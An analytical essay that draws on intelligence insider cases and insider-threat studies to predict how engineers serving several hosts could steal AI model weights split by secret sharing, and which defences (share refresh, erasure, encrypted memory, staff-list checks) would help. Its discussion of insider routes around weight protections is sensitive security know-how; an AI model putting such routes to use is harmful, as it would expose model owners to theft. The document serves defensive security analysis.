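One person can reach several separate systems by holding a job that spans them, keeping copies from successive jobs, holding two posts at once, or working for a vendor that serves many customers. Few of the cases fit neatly into just one of these categories.

Snowden and Teixeira both had jobs that spanned multiple systems. However, Snowden was an administrator only at the NSA, and Teixeira seems to have read intelligence much as an ordinary user would.

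Martin kept copies from successive jobs, though he may have found some of the four agencies' material on a shared network during a single assignment.

Lemma is the only one known to have held two cleared posts at once, but the documented losses would probably have been the same if he had worked only at the State Department. Like Snowden, he stole material through a job that spanned multiple systems.

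The Akhters are the only insiders in the table known to have had privileged access to several organizations' data at once, which they got by working for a vendor to several agencies. Microsoft's engineers also worked for a vendor, but it is unclear whether any of them worked on more than one government cloud.

Schulte fits none of the routes, since he stole from a single network.

### What made the losses possible

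Leftover permissions, often blamed for losses like these, seem to explain only some of them. Closing Schulte's open session would have blocked the method he used for the theft, and closing Muneeb Akhter's account would have prevented the deletions. Snowden kept using his old workstation after he changed jobs, but by then he had been downloading in bulk for eight months. No public evidence suggests that Martin, Teixeira or Lemma relied on permissions left over from earlier work.

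Most of these examples are not privilege creep in the strict sense. The CIA and Opexus had both decided to remove someone's access but had not finished removing it days or minutes later. Only the access Snowden kept from his old position fits the definition. The NSA audit found that the agency could not document who had privileged access, but it did not find that anyone had misused an old permission, so it does not add another example.

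Broad job duties explain much of the access misused in these cases. Snowden moved files between servers, Teixeira maintained JWICS, Lemma transferred files between networks, and the Akhters maintained customers' databases. Their employers had authorized most of that access, and it was still current when they misused it.

But the work did not always require so much access. Teixeira did not need to read the intelligence on JWICS, Lemma needed other agencies' portals only when someone asked for help with one, and Opexus could have divided its customers among its engineers. Each job needed some broad access, but the employer gave more than the job needed because limiting access would have taken money or effort.

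Counting cases of technical insiders would make this argument circular, because such insiders have technical access by definition. Better evidence comes from considering how different controls would have affected each case. Promptly removing old permissions would have left most of the thefts possible, while narrower current access would have made Snowden's, Teixeira's and Lemma's much harder.

Divided records are one explanation for why these people still had access after someone had reason to doubt them. This explanation fits Snowden and Martin best, although the Schulte and Teixeira cases show that records can also be divided within a single organization. Lemma's case gives it little support, because no public record shows that one of his employers had a warning another needed.

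Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found similar failures outside intelligence work. They drew ten lessons for nuclear security from mistakes in fields including banking, gambling and the protection of political leaders. One example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. The Army kept detailed personal files only at an officer's local base and destroyed them when the officer moved. The evaluations that followed Hasan when he moved were all positive, despite his poor work and his open defense of suicide bombers.

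Sharif Mobley's case is closer to that of a shared pool of workers. Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, did maintenance and carried supplies at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He could move around unescorted except in the plants' vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels", but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it. Better record sharing between the plants would not have helped, because nobody had recorded the remarks.

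Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, so the cases show how warnings get lost but not how often.

### Larger samples of insiders

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, examined a larger group of insiders, 83 people who had removed Defense Department material without permission. It included only people who were arrested after November 19, 1985, and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, and a third settled any remaining disagreements. None of the cases in the table meets these conditions, so the study is an independent check on them.

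Its results mostly support the explanation that the jobs themselves gave broad access. Only 4 of the 83 people are known to have used one computer system to get into another, or into a restricted part of the same one, without authorization. Twenty-seven improperly tried to see material outside their need to know. The others seem largely to have taken material they could already reach through their work, although public sources may omit improper access and some of the cases are several decades old.

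The study gives less support to the idea that shared records would have caught most offenders. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it, which may be how investigators caught some of the offenders. In the other 51 cases there is no public sign that anyone noticed.

Martin's two decades of activity were unusual. Of the 79 offenders whose activities the researchers could date, only 11 were active for more than ten years before arrest, while 32 were active for two years or less. Snowden's and Lemma's months of copying are more typical.

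*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), from the same research office, covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offenses, including leakers such as Snowden. It too relies on public sources, but it also counts people who were never convicted if there was clear evidence against them. Sixty-two of the 209 had no clearance when they began, and 21 of those relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. The four routes leave out accomplices, who offer a way around separation because two people can pool their access without either reaching both systems. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes.

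Saboteurs are quite different from spies. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to damage an American organization or harm someone through its computers. The Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security program at Carnegie Mellon University, conducted the study jointly. The researchers used court records, investigators' reports and news articles, and interviewed investigators and representatives of the organizations.

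Of these insiders, 57 percent were given administrator access when they were hired, and another 33 percent were given other privileged access. Only 43 percent were still authorized to use the system when they attacked it. In 26 percent of cases, the organization had never disabled a departed worker's access. In another 31 percent, the organization had disabled it, but the insider got in anyway, for instance with a colleague's password or an account created secretly beforehand. Among 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65 percent of the organizations had not changed them after someone left.

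Muneeb Akhter fits this pattern closely. The study suggests that, at least for sabotage, access that nobody withdrew matters a good deal after all. Revenge was among the motives in 84 percent of the cases, and a fired worker who wants revenge needs a way back in, whereas a spy usually does better by staying in the job. Keeney and colleagues left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so their percentages should not be applied to theft.

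The study also suggests a correction to Bunn and Sagan, who report that 97 percent of such saboteurs had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers beforehand. They cite a later CERT publication, but the number probably comes from the same 49 cases. Keeney and colleagues found that somebody had noticed worrying behavior in 80 percent of the cases, and that in 97 percent of those, the people who noticed included someone at work. This means someone at work had noticed worrying behavior in about 78 percent of all the cases. That is still twice the proportion that Jaros and colleagues found, perhaps because angry employees are easier to notice than spies, or because interviews turn up more than public sources do.

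### Why the cases do not give a rate

All these samples contain only detected offenders. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* draws on more than 1,500 insider cases, but even a sample that large omits undetected offenders. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) limits its statistics to publicly documented incidents, mostly from federal criminal courts. Such records probably miss many thieves who never publish what they take.

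The cases also leave out administrators who never stole anything, and without them it is impossible to calculate how much broad access raises the risk of theft. Suppose that eight of ten known thieves had broad access. If eight in ten of all technical workers also have it, workers with broad access are no more likely than the others to be among the known thieves. If only two in ten have it, they are sixteen times as likely. The ten cases are the same in both scenarios, so telling the scenarios apart requires counting how many honest workers have broad access.

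One known thief among the NSA's roughly 1,000 administrators in 2013 gives a theft rate of 0.1 percent, which is unreliable because the agency disclosed the number of administrators in response to Snowden's leak and nobody knows how many thieves it missed. One agency in the year of its worst leak is also a poor basis for estimating the rate at other agencies or in other years.

### Are contractors unfairly singled out?

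Four of the six cases of known harm involve contractors or a vendor's employees. That proportion means little, because a search for contractors who reached several agencies' secrets will overrepresent contractors.

The wider figures are a reasonable defense of contractors, who look safer than employees on a quick comparison. Only 12 of the 83 offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues were working for federal contractors when they began offending. *Spotlight On*, a CERT paper on 45 cases involving business partners, reports that organizations' direct employees committed more insider crimes than contractors or temporary staff did. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), 20 percent of the incidents in CERT's collection involved a trusted business partner, and 30 percent of those partners were contractors. That is about 6 percent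 of the incidents in the collection, while contractors held about a third of Top Secret clearances in 2016.

The comparison is hasty because many of the people in these samples did not need a clearance for their work. Herbig's figures allow a somewhat better comparison. Contractors made up 12 percent of offenders who began before 1980, 11 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 21 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig thinks the increase probably reflects the government's hiring of more contractors after September 11, 2001, which would not make any individual contractor more dangerous.

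Of the 67 offenders in the most recent group, however, only 37 are known to have had clearances when they began; 29 had none, and one person's status is unknown. If all 14 contractors in the group were among those 37, they made up 38 percent of the cleared offenders, close to contractors' share of Top Secret clearances. The true proportion may be lower, and the clearance figure covers only one level in one year. Still, these numbers are not good evidence that a contractor is more likely to spy than an employee with the same clearance.

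Critics of contracting can accept this and still object that contracting leaves an extra gap between an employer's records and an agency's. That objection would apply even if contractors were somewhat more honest than employees.

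## What the cases predict for engineers who serve several hosts

No company that builds the most capable AI models has publicly described splitting a model's weights among several hosts. The evidence suggests that each host holds a complete copy. If so, an insider at one host may be able to steal the model, and it makes little difference whether that person also works for another host.

Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that its weights sit in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. Anthropic would not discuss specific partnerships, but in the design it published with Pattern Labs, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the host also stores the whole model, in encrypted form. Running the model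 requires full access to the weights, so the host decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system.

Habryka argued that a team at one of these hosts could extract the weights if a senior executive backed the attempt, since the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company's protections also covered cloud environments. A colleague of Clinton's said the threat was outside the scope of Anthropic's security policy. Habryka thought 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as insiders if the term covered hosts' staff, but the colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. The two were probably counting different people, because a technician can open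 a server without having permission to read what is on it.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that its current protections did not cover sophisticated insiders and that no frontier developer met that standard. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December Financial Times report that security reviews placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

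When every host has a complete copy of the weights, sharing engineers can reduce the risk of theft because fewer people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer who could copy the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. If three hosts each have 15 such engineers, with no overlap, the chance that at least one steals the weights that year is about 4.4 percent. If the same 15 engineers serve all three hosts, the chance is 1.5 percent.

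Splitting the weights reverses this, but is still hard at full scale. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data they have split, needs too much communication and processing to scale easily to large language models. An owner could instead split only the stored weights and reassemble them at one host to run the model, but an engineer there could then take the whole model while it ran. The predictions below mainly concern the full design, in which the hosts compute together and never reassemble the weights.

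### How much overlap chance alone would produce

Suppose *N* engineers are qualified to work at any of *h* hosts, and each host gives about *m* of them enough access to read its share. If the hosts choose independently and at random, an engineer has an *m/N* chance of being chosen by any one host and a (*m/N*)^*h* chance of being chosen by all of them. The expected number of engineers with access at every host is therefore *N*(*m/N*)^*h*.

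If three hosts each draw 15 engineers from a pool of 60, each engineer has a one in four chance of serving any given host and a 1 in 64 chance of serving all three. Across the pool, an average of 0.94 engineers could read every share.

| Engineers in the pool | Expected number at all three hosts | Chance of at least one | Expected number at two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.94 | 61% | 9.4 |
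| 200 | 0.08 | 8% | 3.2 |
| 600 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 1.1 |

Making the pool ten times larger cuts the expected number of engineers at all three hosts by a factor of 100, but cuts the number at two or more by a factor of only about nine. An owner who sets the threshold at two therefore needs a much larger pool to avoid overlap.

These pool sizes are only examples, since nobody has published a count of cleared data-center engineers. Random hiring is also a crude assumption. Few people can hold three full-time jobs at once, and even Abraham Lemma is firmly known to have held only two cleared posts simultaneously. The formula probably overestimates overlap for ordinary employees and underestimates it for on-call specialists and vendors' staff, whose job is to serve several customers.

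### What one shared engineer costs

If three hosts each have a separate staff of 15 engineers, and each engineer again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a thief in a year, each host has about a 1.5 percent chance of employing at least one thief. The chance that all three do is 1.5 percent cubed, or about 3.3 in a million. Even then, the thieves would have to find one another and agree to combine their shares.

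One engineer with access at all three hosts raises the chance to at least 1 in 1,000, about 300 times higher. That is still about 44 times lower than the 4.4 percent when each host has a complete copy and its own staff, so a single shared engineer removes much, but not all, of the benefit of splitting the weights. If the same 15 people served every host, the chance would be 1.5 percent whether or not the owner split the weights.

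Staff overlap can account for most of the risk even when it is rare. In a pool of 600, the expected number of engineers who work at all three hosts is 0.009. Multiplying that by the 1 in 1,000 chance of theft gives about 9 in a million a year, nearly three times the figure for separate staffs.

With a threshold of two, separate staffs have about a 0.07 percent chance a year of including thieves at two or more hosts. In the pool of 60, an average of 9.4 people have access at two or more hosts, and the chance that one of them turns thief is about 0.9 percent a year. Overlap multiplies the risk by only about 14, less than at higher thresholds, but the risk itself is much greater.

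The factor of 300 depends on the theft rate, which is invented because the known cases do not supply a real one. If engineers were ten times less likely to steal, the factor would be about 30,000, since three separate thieves would become much rarer while a shared engineer could still act alone. A factor this large also assumes that engineers become thieves independently of one another. An intelligence service that tried to recruit one person at each host would make separate staffs less safe than the calculation suggests, and relatives or friends at different hosts could pool their access without a recruiter.

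### Four routes among hosts

Snowden gained access through a single job that spanned several systems, and of the routes in these cases, his applies least well to AI hosts. Hosts running a split model would have to exchange messages, but unlike the agencies whose pages he copied, they would have no reason to let one another's staff read their shares of the model.

Lemma's two simultaneous posts correspond to an engineer who works part-time or on call for several hosts, which is the situation the formula describes.

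Working for a vendor, as the Akhter brothers did, is the most direct equivalent. The size of the labor pool then hardly matters. If a maintenance company assigns the same five engineers to all three hosts, five people have access to all three, even if thousands of others are qualified. At the illustrative rate, the chance that one of the five becomes a thief is about 0.5 percent a year.

An engineer could follow Harold Martin's route through successive jobs in two ways. In one, she keeps her access after leaving. Suppose she works at three hosts in turn, and each time she moves there is a 10 percent chance that nobody withdraws her old access. The chance that both earlier hosts fail to withdraw it is 1 percent, so among 100 engineers with this history, one on average could still enter all three. Chance hiring produced an average of only 0.009 such people in the pool of 600, so failure to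 withdraw old access could matter more than hiring.

The 10 percent figure is also invented. The two failures may also be linked, for instance if one contractor handles departures for both hosts. Up to 10 percent of these engineers could then have access everywhere. If the hosts reduced each failure to 1 percent and the failures were independent, that share would fall to 1 in 10,000.

In the other version, which is closer to what Martin did, the engineer copies each share before she leaves, so closing her accounts does not help. All 100 engineers in the example would then have had the opportunity, not just one.

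### Refreshing the shares

In *Proactive Secret Sharing*, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) proposed a defense against this kind of slow copying. The holders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret, so copies from different periods cannot be combined to recover it.

In the earlier example with a threshold of two, the secret, 7, starts a sequence that rises by 3 modulo 11, and the hosts hold the next three values, 10, 2 and 5. To refresh these shares, the hosts add a second sequence that starts at 0 and rises by a random step. If the step is 6, they add 6, 1 and 7, and their new shares are 5, 3 and 1. The secret is still 7 because the second sequence starts at 0.

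An engineer who copied the old 10 at the first host and the new 3 at the second would calculate a step of 4 and count back to the wrong secret, 6. She cannot correct the mistake without knowing the random step the hosts added. The same method works for higher thresholds, where the shares are values of a polynomial *f* and the secret is *f*(0). Each holder contributes a random polynomial that equals zero at 0, and every holder adds the values of these polynomials at its own point to its share.

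Herzberg and colleagues gave the example of a secret that has to last five years. With weekly refreshes, a thief has one week instead of five years to reach enough holders. This would be a strong defense against someone who worked as slowly as Martin did, over nearly two decades.

The 1995 scheme does not protect against an engineer who has access at enough hosts in the same week. It relies on the people managing the system being able to remove an intruder, for example by restarting a server, but an authorized engineer would still have access after the restart.

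The scheme also works only if a thief reaches fewer than half of the holders in any period. With three hosts, it can tolerate one compromised host, with a threshold of two shares. An owner who wants to require all three shares needs a different method, such as the one in *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) for cases where most holders are dishonest. The original scheme also relied on a common clock and prompt message delivery, but *APSS* (Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse) later removed that requirement.

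The method also requires hosts to erase their old shares. *Pivot* (2026), which applies the same idea to a cryptographic key, has honest servers delete the old share and all temporary values from the refresh. Routine backups conflict with this requirement. If each host kept a backup from the same week, an engineer could collect all of them over several years, however often the hosts had refreshed their shares since. The CIA's development network, where old data stayed available indefinitely, would not have met this requirement.

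Someone who sees the second host's share change from 2 to 3 during a refresh can work out that the random step was 6, then use it to update an old share copied elsewhere. Herzberg and colleagues therefore counted a server compromised during a refresh as compromised in both periods.

The hosts would have to do this for every model weight. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. If the hosts sent one another a separate number for each, every refresh would move a great deal of data. They could instead send short random seeds and calculate the numbers from those, but would then have to erase the seeds too.

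### Where the comparison with documents breaks down

Splitting the weights probably deters an engineer acting on impulse, because one share is useless alone. It may not deter an engineer working for a foreign government, which could pay for one share and wait to obtain the others.

The size of the weights also helps protect the hosts against theft over a network, but it helps less against an engineer inside the building. At two bytes per weight, one share of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, and the number format needed for joint computation could make it larger. Sending 2 terabytes through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than 18 days. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to approve access to weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. But an engineer inside the building could carry 2 terabytes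 on a single portable drive, and agents seized many times that amount from Martin.

Encrypted memory is probably the most important difference from the intelligence cases. The AI developer Cohere's *Security Model* says that without encryption, an infrastructure provider can read anything in a host's memory. With it, according to the chip maker NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, people with privileged access to the host, its storage or the data center should not be able to see the weights through normal controls.

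In the overlap model, encryption reduces *m*, the number of people at each host who can read its share. If it cuts *m* from 15 to 3 in a pool of 60, the expected number of people who can read all three shares falls from 0.94 to 0.0075, a 125-fold reduction. An owner might find encryption easier than enlarging the pool.

Some exceptions to the protection concern data-center engineers in particular. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through clues such as timing) and a compromised administrator of the system that releases the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who took over an administrator's cloud account could change the key policy and decrypt the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that an attacker with access to the hardware at a third-party host does not have to defeat any trusted software and may be able to intercept weights as they move between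 components.

Such attacks require skill and equipment, whereas the known insiders mostly copied or photographed what they could already open. Encrypted memory would probably stop a thief who used similar methods. A technician trained and equipped by an intelligence service is a more serious concern, but none of these cases involved one.

Sabotage requires much less access, since a host's staff can turn off a machine without reading its memory. If the owner needs all three shares, separate staffs make sabotage more likely, because any of 45 people could stop the model instead of any of 15. If any two shares are enough, an engineer with access at two hosts could still destroy both of their shares, leaving only one. The owner could keep a complete backup, but a single insider could steal it.

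Hosts may also use the same software. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a breach at Fireworks, which runs AI models for others. The breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The paper does not attribute it to an insider, but the incident shows how a failure at one supplier can reach several companies.

### Separate companies with a common administrator

The non-collusion assumption is common in cryptography, and some researchers have studied how to meet it in practice. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, pointed out that a developer who rents machines from several cloud companies still administers all of them, so anyone who steals the developer's credentials can get every share. The owner of a split model would have the same problem, since its operations staff could have overlapping access even if no engineer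 worked for two hosts.

To avoid this, the owner has to give other organizations control of some of the machines, which takes effort. Firefox collects some usage statistics through two servers, one run by the nonprofit ISRG. ISRG's engineers found that even routine testing became difficult when two organizations that release software differently had to do it together. Meta, which uses a similar method to measure advertising, at first needed months to add each new advertiser.

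Some firms that hold cryptocurrency for customers split each signing key among several secure devices, but one company installed and maintained all of them. Suppliers such as Blockdaemon run many of the computers in networks that are supposed to have independent members. These arrangements resemble Opexus more than Lemma's two jobs, because the overlap comes from buying a convenient service.

Dauterman and colleagues proposed letting users audit the system instead. Secure hardware at each location would report which code it was running, and a log that nobody could alter would record every change. In their prototype, this increased the processing time for one operation from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds. Such an audit could expose an engineer who installed altered software at a host, but it would not reveal that the same engineer could enter two server rooms.

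Newer work suggests that hosts will move closer together to gain speed. When parties compute on secret shares, they have to exchange data each time they multiply, so distance slows them down. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, connected two servers directly and redesigned the software for that connection. Their system multiplied a matrix of about a million numbers by a vector about ten times faster than the original software did on a slower local connection.

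They therefore proposed that large cloud companies build small data centers on the same city block, each with its own employees. A suitable 150-meter cable costs only about $500. They suggested that organizations that cannot build a data center rent server space in the same commercial building. The building's operator would have physical access to every party's machines, a risk they hoped to address with tamper-proof cages or guards.

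Liu and colleagues noted that one malicious employee could defeat the whole scheme if both parties used the same cloud data center. But hosts on the same block would also recruit from the same local labor market, and hosts in the same building might share its technicians. Placing hosts close together makes split models fast enough to be useful, but it could also make it more likely that one person has access to more than one host.

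They also argued that cloud companies would not collude because the damage to their reputations would probably exceed the value of the data. That is a good reason to trust the companies, but it hardly applies to an employee who steals without the company's knowledge.

*Silent Guardians* (2026) suggests another way to discourage collusion, which is to use two clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, without requiring either to know about the other. Companies that don't know they are partners can't easily conspire, but they also can't notice that they employ the same engineer. The owner could still collect each host's list of privileged staff, including vendors' employees, and reject anyone who appears on more than one.

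### Predictions and what would refute them

As long as each host holds a complete copy of the weights, an insider who steals them will need access to only one host. A theft that required something from a second host, such as the decryption key, would refute this prediction, but showing only that the thief worked for two hosts would not.

If three hosts each hold part of a model and each give 15 engineers access to their part, some engineers may have access at more than one host. If the hosts hire from the same pool of about 60 people without comparing lists, an audit should find several such engineers. Under random hiring, the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 20,000, so finding none would refute the prediction. Finding no one with access at all three hosts would mean little, because that happens 39 percent of the time. With a pool of 600, an audit would find no overlap between any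 of the hosts about a third of the time, so that result would be inconclusive.

Where hosts share a maintenance vendor, most engineers who serve more than one of them probably work for the vendor. The Akhter case and the shortcuts that Dauterman and colleagues describe both suggest this, although neither involves AI hosts. An audit would refute the prediction if it found that the hosts had hired most of these engineers separately, but it would have to cover vendors' accounts as well as direct employees.

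At hosts that do not regularly make engineers justify their access, some former engineers will probably still be able to get in. This prediction rests mainly on the NSA's missing lists and on the accounts and sessions that Opexus and the CIA left open. Hosts could test it by trying former engineers' accounts, badges, remote sessions and shared passwords. If none of these worked at any of several such hosts, the prediction would be wrong.

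Regularly refreshing the shares should prevent an engineer from rebuilding a model from shares she copied in successive jobs, as long as the hosts erase old shares and she never has access to enough shares within one period. If someone rebuilt the weights from shares of different periods even though both conditions held, the scheme or the software would have failed. A theft from old backups would show only that the hosts had not erased the old shares.

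If encrypted memory works as its makers describe, the engineers who matter most will be those who control the keys or can tamper with the hardware. If an ordinary administrator could read a share through normal maintenance tools, this prediction would be wrong, and the hosts would again have to count everyone with privileged access.

The prediction about detection is the least certain. Snowden and Lemma copied files as part of their jobs, and nobody stopped them for months. An engineer who copied a share during approved maintenance might also look normal to each host, though moving terabytes is harder to hide. An owner could test this by giving the hosts dummy shares and asking an authorized tester with access at several hosts to copy them. If the hosts' monitoring regularly caught the tester before the last share left its host, the intelligence cases would be a poor guide to how long such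 a theft could go unnoticed.
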